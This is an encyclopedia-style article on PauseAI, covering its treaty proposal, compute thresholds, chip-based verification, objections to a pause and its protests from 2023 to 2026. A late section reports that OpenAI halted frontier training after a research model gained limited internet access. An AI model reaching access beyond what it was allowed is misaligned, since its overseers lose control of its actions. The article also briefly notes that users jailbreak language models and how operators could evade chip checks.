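# PauseAI: the grassroots movement for an international pause on frontier AI

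## How PauseAI began and the treaty it proposes

PauseAI is an international campaign for a treaty between governments that would pause the training of the most powerful general-purpose AI systems, usually called frontier AI. The pause would last until developers know how to build such systems safely and the public can keep them under democratic control. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and it has since grown into a federation of national groups. PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership and approach. PauseAI's members worry most about extinction risk, the chance that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people. They mostly expect that danger to come from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

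### From an open letter to a campaign

The idea of a pause reached the general public two months before PauseAI existed. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, an American non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but the laboratories carried on. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause should fall. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that six months was far too short and that the halt should be indefinite.

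Meindertsma agreed with Yudkowsky about how long a pause should last. He had started to worry after reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on how machines more capable than people might escape human control. But for about seven years he treated AI safety as an interesting problem for somebody else to fix, he recalled in *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it safely?* (2024), an episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking. GPT-3 and GPT-4 convinced him that the danger could arrive in his lifetime, and for about two months he cried every few days. When Meaker (2023) profiled him for WIRED in *Safety First*, he told her that every goodbye to his parents or friends felt as if it could be the last. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk, and the group's first public action was a protest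 outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

His argument for acting at once is that alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend, progresses more slowly than the systems' abilities. As evidence, he told Clearer Thinking that users had "jailbroken" virtually every large language model on the market, finding prompts that made it do things its developers had trained it to refuse. Meanwhile, researchers had quickly shortened their forecasts of how long AI would take to reach superhuman ability. Meindertsma's personal judgement was that the next training run had a more than 1 per cent chance of creating a dangerous system, which he considered too high. His argument rests mainly on his claim that governments can reverse a pause, while nobody can reverse the creation of a superhuman intelligence.

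### A proposal in successive versions

PauseAI publishes its treaty proposal as a web page and revises it. In the version dated 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and wanted every member state of the United Nations to sign. A system would count as more powerful if it passed any one of these tests:

- It has more than 10^12 (a trillion) parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model that training sets.
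- Its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP, one FLOP being a single arithmetic operation by a computer.
- Its expected capabilities exceed GPT-4's.

Developers could cross the line only if they could guarantee safety.

By 4 February 2025 the campaign had lost patience with the AI summits, the intergovernmental meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. PauseAI (2025) wrote in that day's version that the summits had produced nothing legally binding and that there might be no time for ordinary treaty-making. It asked for a fast new process that would involve both the United States and China, win the support of all countries, and let no single country veto the result. These conditions seem hard to reconcile, because if American and Chinese participation is crucial, either government can block the treaty by staying away, whatever the voting rules.

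The February version also replaced GPT-4 in the tests with an expected score above 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4 per cent for GPT-4, so the threshold barely changed, but PauseAI now used the tests to define "general AI" itself. Size is a strange measure of generality, since a very large model trained only on weather data would count as "general" once it passed 10^25 FLOP. PauseAI adds, however, that it does not mean to restrict narrow systems such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The definition is deliberately loose because, according to PauseAI's *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?*, a powerful enough narrow model may pick up dangerous general abilities. An apparently earlier draft of the same page gave a more practical reason, which was that developers would have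 strong incentives to stretch any definition of "narrow".

In the April 2026 version, PauseAI (2026) calls the treaty's supervisory body the AI Safety Agency and adds a power that was not in the February 2025 text. A "sufficiently large" coalition of countries could veto the deployment of a superhuman system even after experts had judged it safe, and could object to the instructions or values its makers had given it. The effect of this power would depend heavily on how large the coalition had to be. The veto applies to the deployment of a finished system, so it is consistent with the earlier demand that no single country be able to block the treaty.

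PauseAI modeled the agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In the 2024 and 2025 versions, the agency must approve every deployment, after experts have tested the model and tried to make it misbehave. It also approves new training runs above a certain size and convenes regular meetings on safety research. It would have more power than the IAEA because it would both inspect and license. IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators license the reactors.

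The text is weakest on how a pause would end. PauseAI has called the pause "temporary" since February 2025, yet in both earlier versions it allows that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case nobody should ever train such systems. Its page on how a pause could go wrong lists two very different conditions for restarting: a broad consensus that developers know how to proceed safely, and the arrival of "provably safe" AI. Meindertsma told Clearer Thinking that "provably safe" means a mathematical guarantee against very unsafe behaviour. The host, Spencer Greenberg, objected that an AI able to find flaws in its owner's software could find them in anyone else's, so no proof could confine the skill to good uses. Meindertsma conceded the point. He did not know exactly how to define provable safety and was not convinced that anyone could build it, and he fell back on the argument that a pause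 is reversible. That is a reason to start a pause, but a company would still not know what it had to show to resume.

### What the thresholds would catch

A rule of thumb puts the computation used to train a language model at 6 × parameters × training tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token, and four more to work out how the parameter should change. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

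6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times PauseAI's computing limit, though the model has well under half the parameters the treaty allows. Exceeding one limit is enough, so the treaty would have barred the training run. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has slightly over a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion of them on any one token. Counting those 32 billion, training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is under the computing limit, so only the parameter test and the MMLU test would stop the developer.

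The rule that the agency must approve training runs above a certain size would cover much smaller models than the computing limit does. PauseAI gives 1 billion parameters as an example threshold and does not confine the rule to general models. A model of that size, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, needs about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, some 80,000 times less than the computing limit. One modern data-centre chip could train it in three or four days. The largest version of OpenAI's Whisper, which transcribes speech, has about 1.5 billion parameters, and biologists have trained protein models ten times that size. Read literally, the rule would require university laboratories to get permission from an international agency to train such models. PauseAI says that virtually all narrow models fall outside its restrictions because they tend to be small, which is fair for the trillion-parameter limit but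 wrong for a threshold of 1 billion.

The MMLU test is now the most outdated. In 2024 Alibaba reported a score of 86.1 per cent for a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters. Its 18 trillion training tokens imply about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. A year later OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which scores 90 per cent and runs on a single data-centre chip. Many ordinary models now reach what was a frontier score in 2023. Another difficulty with the test, which PauseAI admits, is that developers cannot reliably predict a model's capabilities before they train it.

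In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, a more careful treatment that Meindertsma later co-authored, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) defend limits on training computation as an indirect but measurable proxy for danger. They argue that tests for specific dangerous abilities miss failures nobody has thought of. But they accept that better algorithms will make any fixed limit obsolete. One widely used estimate is that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP would need an eighth as much two years later, and the limit would no longer cover it. They propose that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model matches the previous best performance with less computation. Broad ability tests such as MMLU would then help adjust the limit instead of triggering the pause, which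 is a better use for them than the one in PauseAI's own proposal.

Other texts also set compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a rule applies, but attach very different consequences to them.

| Text | Threshold | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal, February 2025 | 10^25 FLOP | No training unless developers can guarantee safety |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers notify the European Commission, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents |
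| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents; the largest also publish a safety framework |
| MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | No training; developers must declare runs above 10^22 FLOP and accept monitoring |

Meta's model would be illegal to train under PauseAI's text and MIRI's, legal but supervised in Europe, and below the threshold in California. MIRI's draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is the proposal most similar to PauseAI's treaty, but it is stricter. It is also more practical about how the rules change and who has power over them. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a technical body revises the thresholds, and its director can make emergency changes that last up to thirty days without further approval. A council above that body, at first only the United States and China, decides unanimously,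 so each government has the veto that PauseAI hopes to avoid.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals that includes PauseAI's, recommends a milder design. Training above a threshold could go ahead under audit, and a network of national safety institutes could stop it if the risk became unacceptable. PauseAI's treaty would instead keep development halted until developers could show that it is safe.

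### Checking compliance through chips

All of these limits depend on somebody noticing a forbidden training run. PauseAI's answer is hardware. In PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, the example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained on 25,000 Nvidia chips costing about $10,000 each, or some $250 million of equipment. Very few companies can make such chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the best ones, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces roughly 90 per cent of modern AI chips. Copying this supply chain would probably take over a decade even for an advanced country, according to the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*

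PauseAI lists ten ways to verify that nobody is breaking the treaty. Some work from a distance, using satellite and infrared images of data centres, electricity use, customs records and unusual payments. Others need the host country's consent, such as inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI companies. Whistleblowers could report from the inside. The remaining methods rely on the chips themselves, which would report their location or use. PauseAI favours a version in which new firmware, the software built into a chip, stops the chip after a set amount of work unless its owner holds a licence. A public authority would keep the cryptographic keys, and PauseAI thinks the scheme could be running within a year. It also acknowledges that operators can evade checks by hiding a data centre underground, faking a chip's location or modifying the firmware.

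Chipmakers can also partly work around these monopolies. China's SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips without ASML's best machines, though many are faulty, and the American company Groq has designed AI chips for an older manufacturing process. PauseAI has nonetheless concentrated on ASML, the Dutch supplier. At a protest in Amsterdam in December, PauseAI (2025) demanded that ASML supply only customers who commit to a moratorium on superintelligence, accept independent verification, and require the same of their own business customers.

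PauseAI acknowledges a further limit of chip controls in its proposal. It expects that one day somebody will be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, leaving no conspicuous data centre to inspect. The 2024 and 2025 versions therefore both say that, in the long term, governments should consider restricting the publication of more efficient training algorithms and limiting improvements in chips. PauseAI compares the ban on publication to existing bans on illegal pornography. These clauses are far more intrusive than the rest of the proposal, because they would affect university computer science and the whole semiconductor industry, while a ban on giant training runs affects only a handful of companies.

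### Objections to a pause

In September 2023, writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, debated pausing AI development. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found some agreement that a pause would involve a ban on frontier models, monitoring of high-performance chips, and export bans against countries that refuse to join. Participants disagreed about whether this could work and whether it would do good. One of them, the AI researcher Nora Belrose, wrote "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", an early argument against a pause that PauseAI quotes and answers.

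The most familiar objection is that rivals, above all China, would overtake whoever paused. PauseAI has given two answers that are hard to reconcile. On its page about how a pause could go wrong, it agrees that a national pause might let a worse actor get there first and so be worse than no pause at all, which is why it wants a treaty. But PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* claims that a ban in the United States alone, or even in California alone, would halt cutting-edge development, because China and everyone else are "pretty far behind". That may have been defensible when it was written. By late 2026, though, the best Chinese models trailed the American leaders by only some months, and an American pause of any length would use up that lead, so only the treaty still answers the objection.

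A treaty needs China to sign and some way of dealing with countries that do not. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects statements such as one by Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Yi has also signed a call to pause giant AI experiments. This shows that some prominent Chinese scientists are worried, but it does not commit the Chinese government to anything. PauseAI proposes economic sanctions against countries that break the treaty and, "in extreme cases", perhaps military intervention. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on Yudkowsky and Soares's site, makes the same case at greater length and argues that saving humanity would justify even a war.

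Belrose's best-known argument is that when a pause ended, developers would gain years of hardware improvements at once, and AI might leap ahead faster than anyone could test it. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one. PauseAI calls this a serious concern. It replies that it would also pause the relevant chip improvements, and that nobody should lift the pause until safe AI is possible, however good chips have become. This reply works, but it makes the sweeping hardware clause essential. Improvements in algorithms would be even harder to pause, and PauseAI concedes that software is harder to trace than chips. Daniel Tan added in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that recent gains come increasingly from giving a finished model more computation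 while it answers, which a limit on training computation does not cover. PauseAI supports pausing these run-time improvements too, but has no comparable way to enforce such a pause.

Belrose also argued that safety researchers learn by experimenting on strong models, so a pause would slow the work it is meant to make time for. PauseAI replies that the agency could approve particular large training runs. But it would approve only those whose safety developers could assure, and the experiments are supposed to provide that assurance. If this route fails, PauseAI's fallback is to use other technologies to make people more intelligent. This is the least convincing of its replies.

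PauseAI thinks large AI projects are too conspicuous for a ban to drive them into secret. They need special buildings and enormous amounts of power, and inspectors can track chip sales. PauseAI also estimates that non-state groups could not secretly gather enough resources to train human-level AI until at least a decade after the big companies could, but it offers no calculation behind that figure. Inspectors could probably detect a training run the size of GPT-4's, but the falling cost of training is again a problem, because it makes the project that must be hidden smaller every year.

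Many people who share PauseAI's fear of AI think such a treaty is unachievable. In response, PauseAI cites opinion polls, which it reads as showing that almost 70 per cent of the public supports a pause, and points to past agreements. It notes that emissions of ozone-depleting substances have fallen by more than 99 per cent since 1986 under the Montreal Protocol, and that 185 states have signed the Biological Weapons Convention. But industry had substitutes for the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol banned. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after signing it. Still, the two agreements show that governments sometimes give up a profitable or powerful technology, and do so more reliably when an alternative exists or cheating is visible.

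PauseAI's estimate of the opposition has changed. In *The Feasibility of a Pause*, it argued that few companies were able to lobby against a pause. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), by two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, described an industry able to exert concentrated and well-funded pressure. They argue that nobody tries to stop the AI race partly because people believe it is unstoppable, and that politicians will act once organised voters give them an incentive. Even if the treaty never comes, they add, those voters will still help any other serious safety policy. The MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, think their own version of the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say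 the political will does not yet exist.

### Governments and companies in late 2026

The closest proposal to PauseAI's in a national legislature is a US bill. Fortune (2026) reported that in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* says that the bill, which Sanders drew up with Representative Greg Casar, would ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator was running and had set clear rules for reviewing models. That condition is easier to meet than PauseAI's, since a government can set up a regulator without anyone having solved alignment. The bill also covers only one country, which PauseAI considers risky.

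On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed, and PauseAI considers both countries essential to a treaty.

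In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. In "Managing frontier AI risk", published in November, OpenAI explained that it had also halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It removed live internet access from frontier training before resuming. OpenAI itself decided when to stop, for how long and on what conditions to restart, and it did not need any outside body to agree that resuming was safe.

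## Protests from Brussels in 2023 to London in 2026

PauseAI's first protests were tiny. Politico counted five protesters when it demonstrated outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels in May 2023, during an event on AI. The first British protest was outside Google DeepMind's London office the same year. Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) that only he and the organiser turned up. By November 2026 PauseAI could bring at least several hundred people to Downing Street. People in and around the movement disagree about how fast it is growing and how many of the marchers share its fear of extinction.

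### Protests at the AI summits

PauseAI timed many of its early protests to the AI summits. On 21 October 2023, shortly before the first summit, it called demonstrations in seven places in six countries, including San Francisco, The Hague and Melbourne. In the announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, the organisers complained that politicians mostly met the heads of AI companies and that no draft law would prevent or even delay superintelligence. According to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety 6* (2023), the next protest was on 1 November at Bletchley Park, where the summit took place. Governments there signed a declaration that AI could do catastrophic harm. Meindertsma thought the declaration was a small first step and wanted binding treaties.

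Summits suit PauseAI's strategy because only governments can sign a treaty, and one of them has to bring the others together. Da Rui and Fournes cite Britain's role at Bletchley as an example. A summit also gives chapters in many countries a common date, so that small protests in each can together become one international news story. On 13 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, PauseAI's supporters protested in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway. Meindertsma said the people attending the summit were the only ones with the power to stop the race.

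PauseAI also targeted companies. In February 2024 it protested outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, partly because OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses of its models. VentureBeat reported dozens of protesters. In May a sign in San Francisco urged OpenAI's employees to quit.

In Britain, turnout stayed low for two years. Miller (2026) wrote in *One year of PauseAI UK* that no protest there had drawn 50 people before about spring 2025. A commenter on his post put the protests of November 2023 and May 2024 at about 20 people each. In February 2025, when the summit was in Paris, the London turnout was surprisingly poor. Miller said he had been busy and had put far less work into it, and that attendance always depends strongly on the work spent organising. The group treats turnout as a sign of public concern, but it partly reflects how hard the organisers worked.

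A protest at Google DeepMind in June 2025 drew a larger crowd. For the India summit in February 2026, PauseAI coordinated emails to politicians. Its big march that month went to company offices rather than the summit.

### The London march of February 2026

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI UK marched with groups that campaign mostly about the harm AI already does. Its main partner was Pull the Plug. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Frieda Lurken, who also helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, had started the group only a few months earlier. The marchers set off from OpenAI's London office and stopped for speeches at Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. Afterwards, people discussed their worries about AI in small groups at an "assembly".

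In its press release, PauseAI (2026) demanded that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause, and said that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already agreed in principle. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), a marcher called Phil remembered Hassabis's exact words as "I think so" and wished Hassabis were more committed. PauseAI also complained that the British government had promised to make AI safety a priority but had not even opened a consultation on new laws.

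PauseAI counted more than 300 marchers and called the march the largest protest so far specifically about AI. Transformer also estimated 300 at the peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. Phil guessed 300, with a likely range of 200 to 500. A media volunteer for Extinction Rebellion UK wrote of "thousands" in the group's *March Against the Machines* (2026), far more than any other count.

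The number who came for PauseAI is much less clear. Miller says PauseAI and Pull the Plug had equal numbers. A commenter on Phil's post guessed from online sign-ups that Pull the Plug had three supporters there for every one of PauseAI's, but Miller says PauseAI had more sign-ups.

The split affects Miller's claim that attendance doubles about every seven months. Growth from 20 people in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 is 3.9 doublings in 27 months, or one every 6.9 months. If PauseAI's share of the march was 150, the doubling time is 9.3 months. Miller accepted that this kind of objection was "basically valid" and said he had not meant the seven months as a precise figure.

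Even at his rate, the march of a million people he describes as one possible route to a pause would not happen until late 2032. His scenario therefore depends on a serious but survivable AI disaster to get more people to protest. He puts the chance of a big enough disaster at about 30 per cent, and the commenter puts it at 10 per cent.

### Did the speakers mention extinction?

Some of the marchers who worry most about extinction were disappointed. One commented on da Rui and Fournes's post that they had heard a PauseAI representative give a speech that did not mention extinction. The commenter had noticed the same omission in campaigns to contact British MPs, and thought it was a mistake even if it was tactical.

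Transformer, however, reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke of existential risk. Both accounts may be right, since PauseAI had several speakers and someone who heard only part of what they said could easily have missed the mention of extinction. In the passage Transformer quotes, Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, lists safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity as the marchers' concerns. Irina Tavera, its organising director, warned about autonomous weapons and drew a parallel with the dawn of nuclear weapons.

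Phil, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, liked Fournes's speech but thought a "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood overshadowed the few references to extinction. One speaker attacked monopolies, another complained that nuclear reactors would power data centres, and part of the crowd chanted "Stop the slop!" In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono complained instead of too much "doomer" rhetoric about artificial general intelligence, and thought it amounted to hype for the technology.

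PauseAI's account of the assembly is harder to defend. Da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". The commenter who had missed any mention of extinction also attended the assembly and replied that nobody there converged on anything. People sat at tables of about eight and shared their worries, and one person from each table read out a summary. Before the march began, the organising groups had already agreed to demand a pause.

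Phil's account supports the commenter. At his table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. Another table reported that everyone there could agree that apps such as WhatsApp should let users hide their AI buttons. The final summary put extinction first in a long list of concerns. Da Rui and Fournes offer no evidence that anybody changed their mind.

### Why PauseAI wants a broad movement

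Da Rui and Fournes want a mass movement within two to three years and think this requires a "broad church". They take their theory of protest from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. By those criteria, the February march gained numbers but lost some unity.

Miller also reasons that people find job losses and autonomous weapons easier to imagine than extinction. He treats these worries as important in themselves and as a way to lead people towards concern about extinction. Some evidence supports the first step. Research by Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to Transformer, which saw the research. PauseAI tried the same approach in a 2026 campaign about jobs, which included three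 simultaneous demonstrations in French cities.

The danger is that many people never take the next step. A director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half of those who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances. He said that PauseAI Australia focuses on extinction when talking to politicians and journalists, and steers conversations about data centres back to it. His figure is only an impression, but he volunteers for PauseAI and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

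The difficulty predates the alliance with Pull the Plug. Another commenter on Phil's post recalled that at a PauseAI protest outside OpenAI in March 2024, the most talented speaker by far condemned AI companies over violence against Palestinians.

Miller's main safeguard is the name, because a group called PauseAI cannot quietly drop its central demand. Da Rui and Fournes add rules that require each chapter to adopt common positions and a code of conduct, and to refer important press requests to the central communications director. PauseAI can stop a chapter that breaks these rules from using its name. The leaders also watch for supporters who describe themselves in anti-technology terms, and they promise "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment".

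These rules apply only to PauseAI's own people, so it had no control over its partners' speakers in February. Phil guessed that those speakers outnumbered PauseAI's and set the tone of the day. Marching beside placards that cursed AI in general seems hard to reconcile with the promise of non-association. According to a commenter on Phil's post, a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement later set off a long debate in PauseAI UK's group chat, and the opponents of the word probably won.

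Another worry is that industry could capture a popular movement and turn its support into rules that entrench the biggest companies. PauseAI answers that a precise demand makes it easy to notice when someone substitutes a different one. This seems right, within limits, but it is also a reason not to soften the demand to please allies.

### Downing Street in autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026 PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest to a warning by Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Foot gave no turnout but reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign within days. Miller credited the surge to warnings from AI researchers. He told Foot that PauseAI's demand was easier to meet than climate campaigners'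 demands, because the group asks only that companies not develop the next generation of AI, not that people stop using energy.

On 21 November PauseAI marched from the BBC to Downing Street. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts the turnout in the hundreds. Placards called AI the stupidest way to die and said it was not too late to regulate. The speakers, whom the agency does not name, asked the government for stricter rules.

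The higher figure, about 1,000, comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), an article published two weeks later on a small AI news site. Mills does not say who counted. At one doubling every seven months, February's 300 marchers would have become about 710 by then. A crowd of 1,000 would be well above that, but "hundreds" could mean more or fewer. Mills also reports a stronger demand than the Turkish agency does, for a moratorium on advanced AI until there are verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls.

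### How other groups' demands differ

Two other marches in 2026 had quite different aims. On 11 July, Stop the AI Race led a march in San Francisco from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's. According to *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan 2026), the marchers demanded that the head of every major AI laboratory publicly commit to pausing if every other major laboratory credibly does the same. This would need no treaty and would not make any company stop alone, but somebody would still have to judge which promises were credible. Sloan came because the demand was so precise, and would not have joined a march against AI in general. His is only one case, but it suggests that a broader message does not always bring a bigger crowd.

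Pull the Plug marched with Extinction Rebellion on 5 December, again from the BBC to Downing Street, and Mills reports that hundreds of people took part. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright, environmental damage and harm to marginalised groups. It calls for regulation and democratic oversight, and mentions neither extinction nor a pause. According to Transformer, the group's distinctive aim is legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI. Such an assembly might vote for the pause that PauseAI wants, but it might just as well vote to continue development under stricter rules.

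### Research on whether protests work

No one seems to have studied whether PauseAI's protests have changed public opinion or policy. Da Rui and Fournes point to press coverage instead. The BBC and MIT Technology Review covered the February march, and newspapers including the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal illustrated articles about public concern with pictures of protesters demanding a pause. This coverage is evidence that editors noticed PauseAI, but it doesn't show much about what readers thought.

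*Go Mobilize*, a historical study on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares AI protests with those against genetically modified crops, which helped bring about a de facto moratorium in Europe in the late 1990s. It notes that the crop protests also received far more coverage than their size would suggest. The comparison is encouraging for PauseAI, but one success does not show how often small protests fail. The study identifies a lack of political allies as the main obstacle for AI protesters, and that obstacle is less severe now that a US senator has promised a bill for a pause.

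A more systematic study, *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), analysed 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those who build, use or govern AI. Three researchers coded the cases, which were narrowed down from 87 candidates. Success was often partial or reversible, and it depended partly on whether the harm was tangible and whether the challengers had formed a visible coalition. Extinction is a less tangible harm because it has not happened, so PauseAI may gain from allies who have already lost work to AI. But Pi and colleagues deliberately chose prominent, well-documented cases, so the sample is a poor guide to how often such campaigns succeed.

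The best causal evidence on whether protests work comes from a much larger movement. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), the economist Andreas Madestam and colleagues used rain as a natural experiment to study the American Tea Party's rallies of 15 April 2009. Where the weather was good, more people came, and the Republicans won more votes in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester brought in more than one extra vote. Since rain has nothing to do with local politics, this is good evidence that turnout itself can matter. But those rallies drew hundreds of thousands of people and helped one party, whereas PauseAI is nonpartisan and its largest march drew at most about a thousand.

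## National chapters, lobbying and money

Marches show politicians that some voters care about AI, but they last only a few hours. Between protests, PauseAI recruits volunteers in national groups and trains them to email their representatives, ask for meetings and recruit others.

### Why politicians who agree do not act

Da Rui and Fournes explain their strategy with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. An expert from ControlAI, a group that lobbies politicians about extinction risk, gives her an excellent briefing. She mostly believes it but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry whose investment her own government is seeking, and her voters never write to her about AI. If they had written steadily for six months, she could have justified acting on the same briefing to her colleagues.

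PauseAI leaves most of the work of briefing politicians to other groups and tries to build a constituency of organised voters whom politicians can see, count and expect to remember the issue. Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to fund managers. Clients forgive a manager who loses money when the whole market falls, but they leave one who loses money when others don't. Similarly, a politician takes less of a risk by voicing fears about AI if many respectable people have already done so publicly.

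The post's real example is Saskia Bricmont, an MEP who told PauseAI in February 2026 that she agreed with it but needed more public support. This is weak evidence, since asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline. An Australian volunteer commented on the post that a politician's staffer had claimed no constituent had ever raised AI, although surveys found that four-fifths of the public worried about its harms. Both stories fit the theory that worried people rarely contact their representatives, but they don't show that a politician would act if more people did.

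Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for an international pause:

1. A public mandate visible enough that leaders gain politically by signing.
2. Enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible position.
3. Enough political will in several major powers to make refusing to cooperate unattractive.
4. A technical and legal framework that is ready to use.
5. The capacity to turn a sudden opening, almost certainly created by some dramatic event, into political action.

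PauseAI claims to supply the first, third and fifth conditions, and leaves the others mostly to scientists and policy organisations. The fifth is the main reason it wants money now. A crisis may bring a surge of support, but only a movement that already has organisers can use it. By June 2026, PauseAI had tested its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos. It sent a broadcast that volunteers found useful for explaining the news to people they knew, but this is far from changing a government's policy.

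### From a volunteer network to a federation

Until late 2025, about twenty people shared PauseAI's leadership. Different members turned up to each meeting, and they made many decisions in a sprawling Discord server. In December 2025 PauseAI began replacing this arrangement with a small paid team led by Fournes, who had worked for the movement full-time without pay for two years, mostly in France. He reports to a board chaired by Meindertsma. A council of senior volunteers and chapter leaders now advises the team.

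The new Federation Charter lets chapters add to, but not contradict, their common positions and code of conduct. Chapters decide almost everything else, including which politicians to approach and which of their own campaigns to run. They are also becoming separate legal entities that raise their own money. PauseAI US cooperates with the chapters only informally.

The central team can revoke a chapter's licence to use the PauseAI name, but in June 2026 it was still taking ownership of the web domains and social media channels that chapters use. Until it finishes, an expelled chapter could lose the name but keep much of its audience.

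PauseAI hopes to grow by having each organiser train the next ones. In Germany, a full-time volunteer helps a new local leader plan a first event, travels to the city to hand out flyers, and then brings the group into a monthly call. Da Rui and Fournes base this method partly on the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends among the participants and earlier organising experience.

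About two hundred people apply to volunteer each month, more than PauseAI can take in. But early groups often depended on one or two people, and some collapsed when those people moved away or became busy.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro campaign

In its best-documented lobbying campaign, PauseAI asked for much less than a pause. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and fifteen other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were voluntary promises about testing and transparency. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published a safety report on the model. PauseAI accused Google of breaking its promises.

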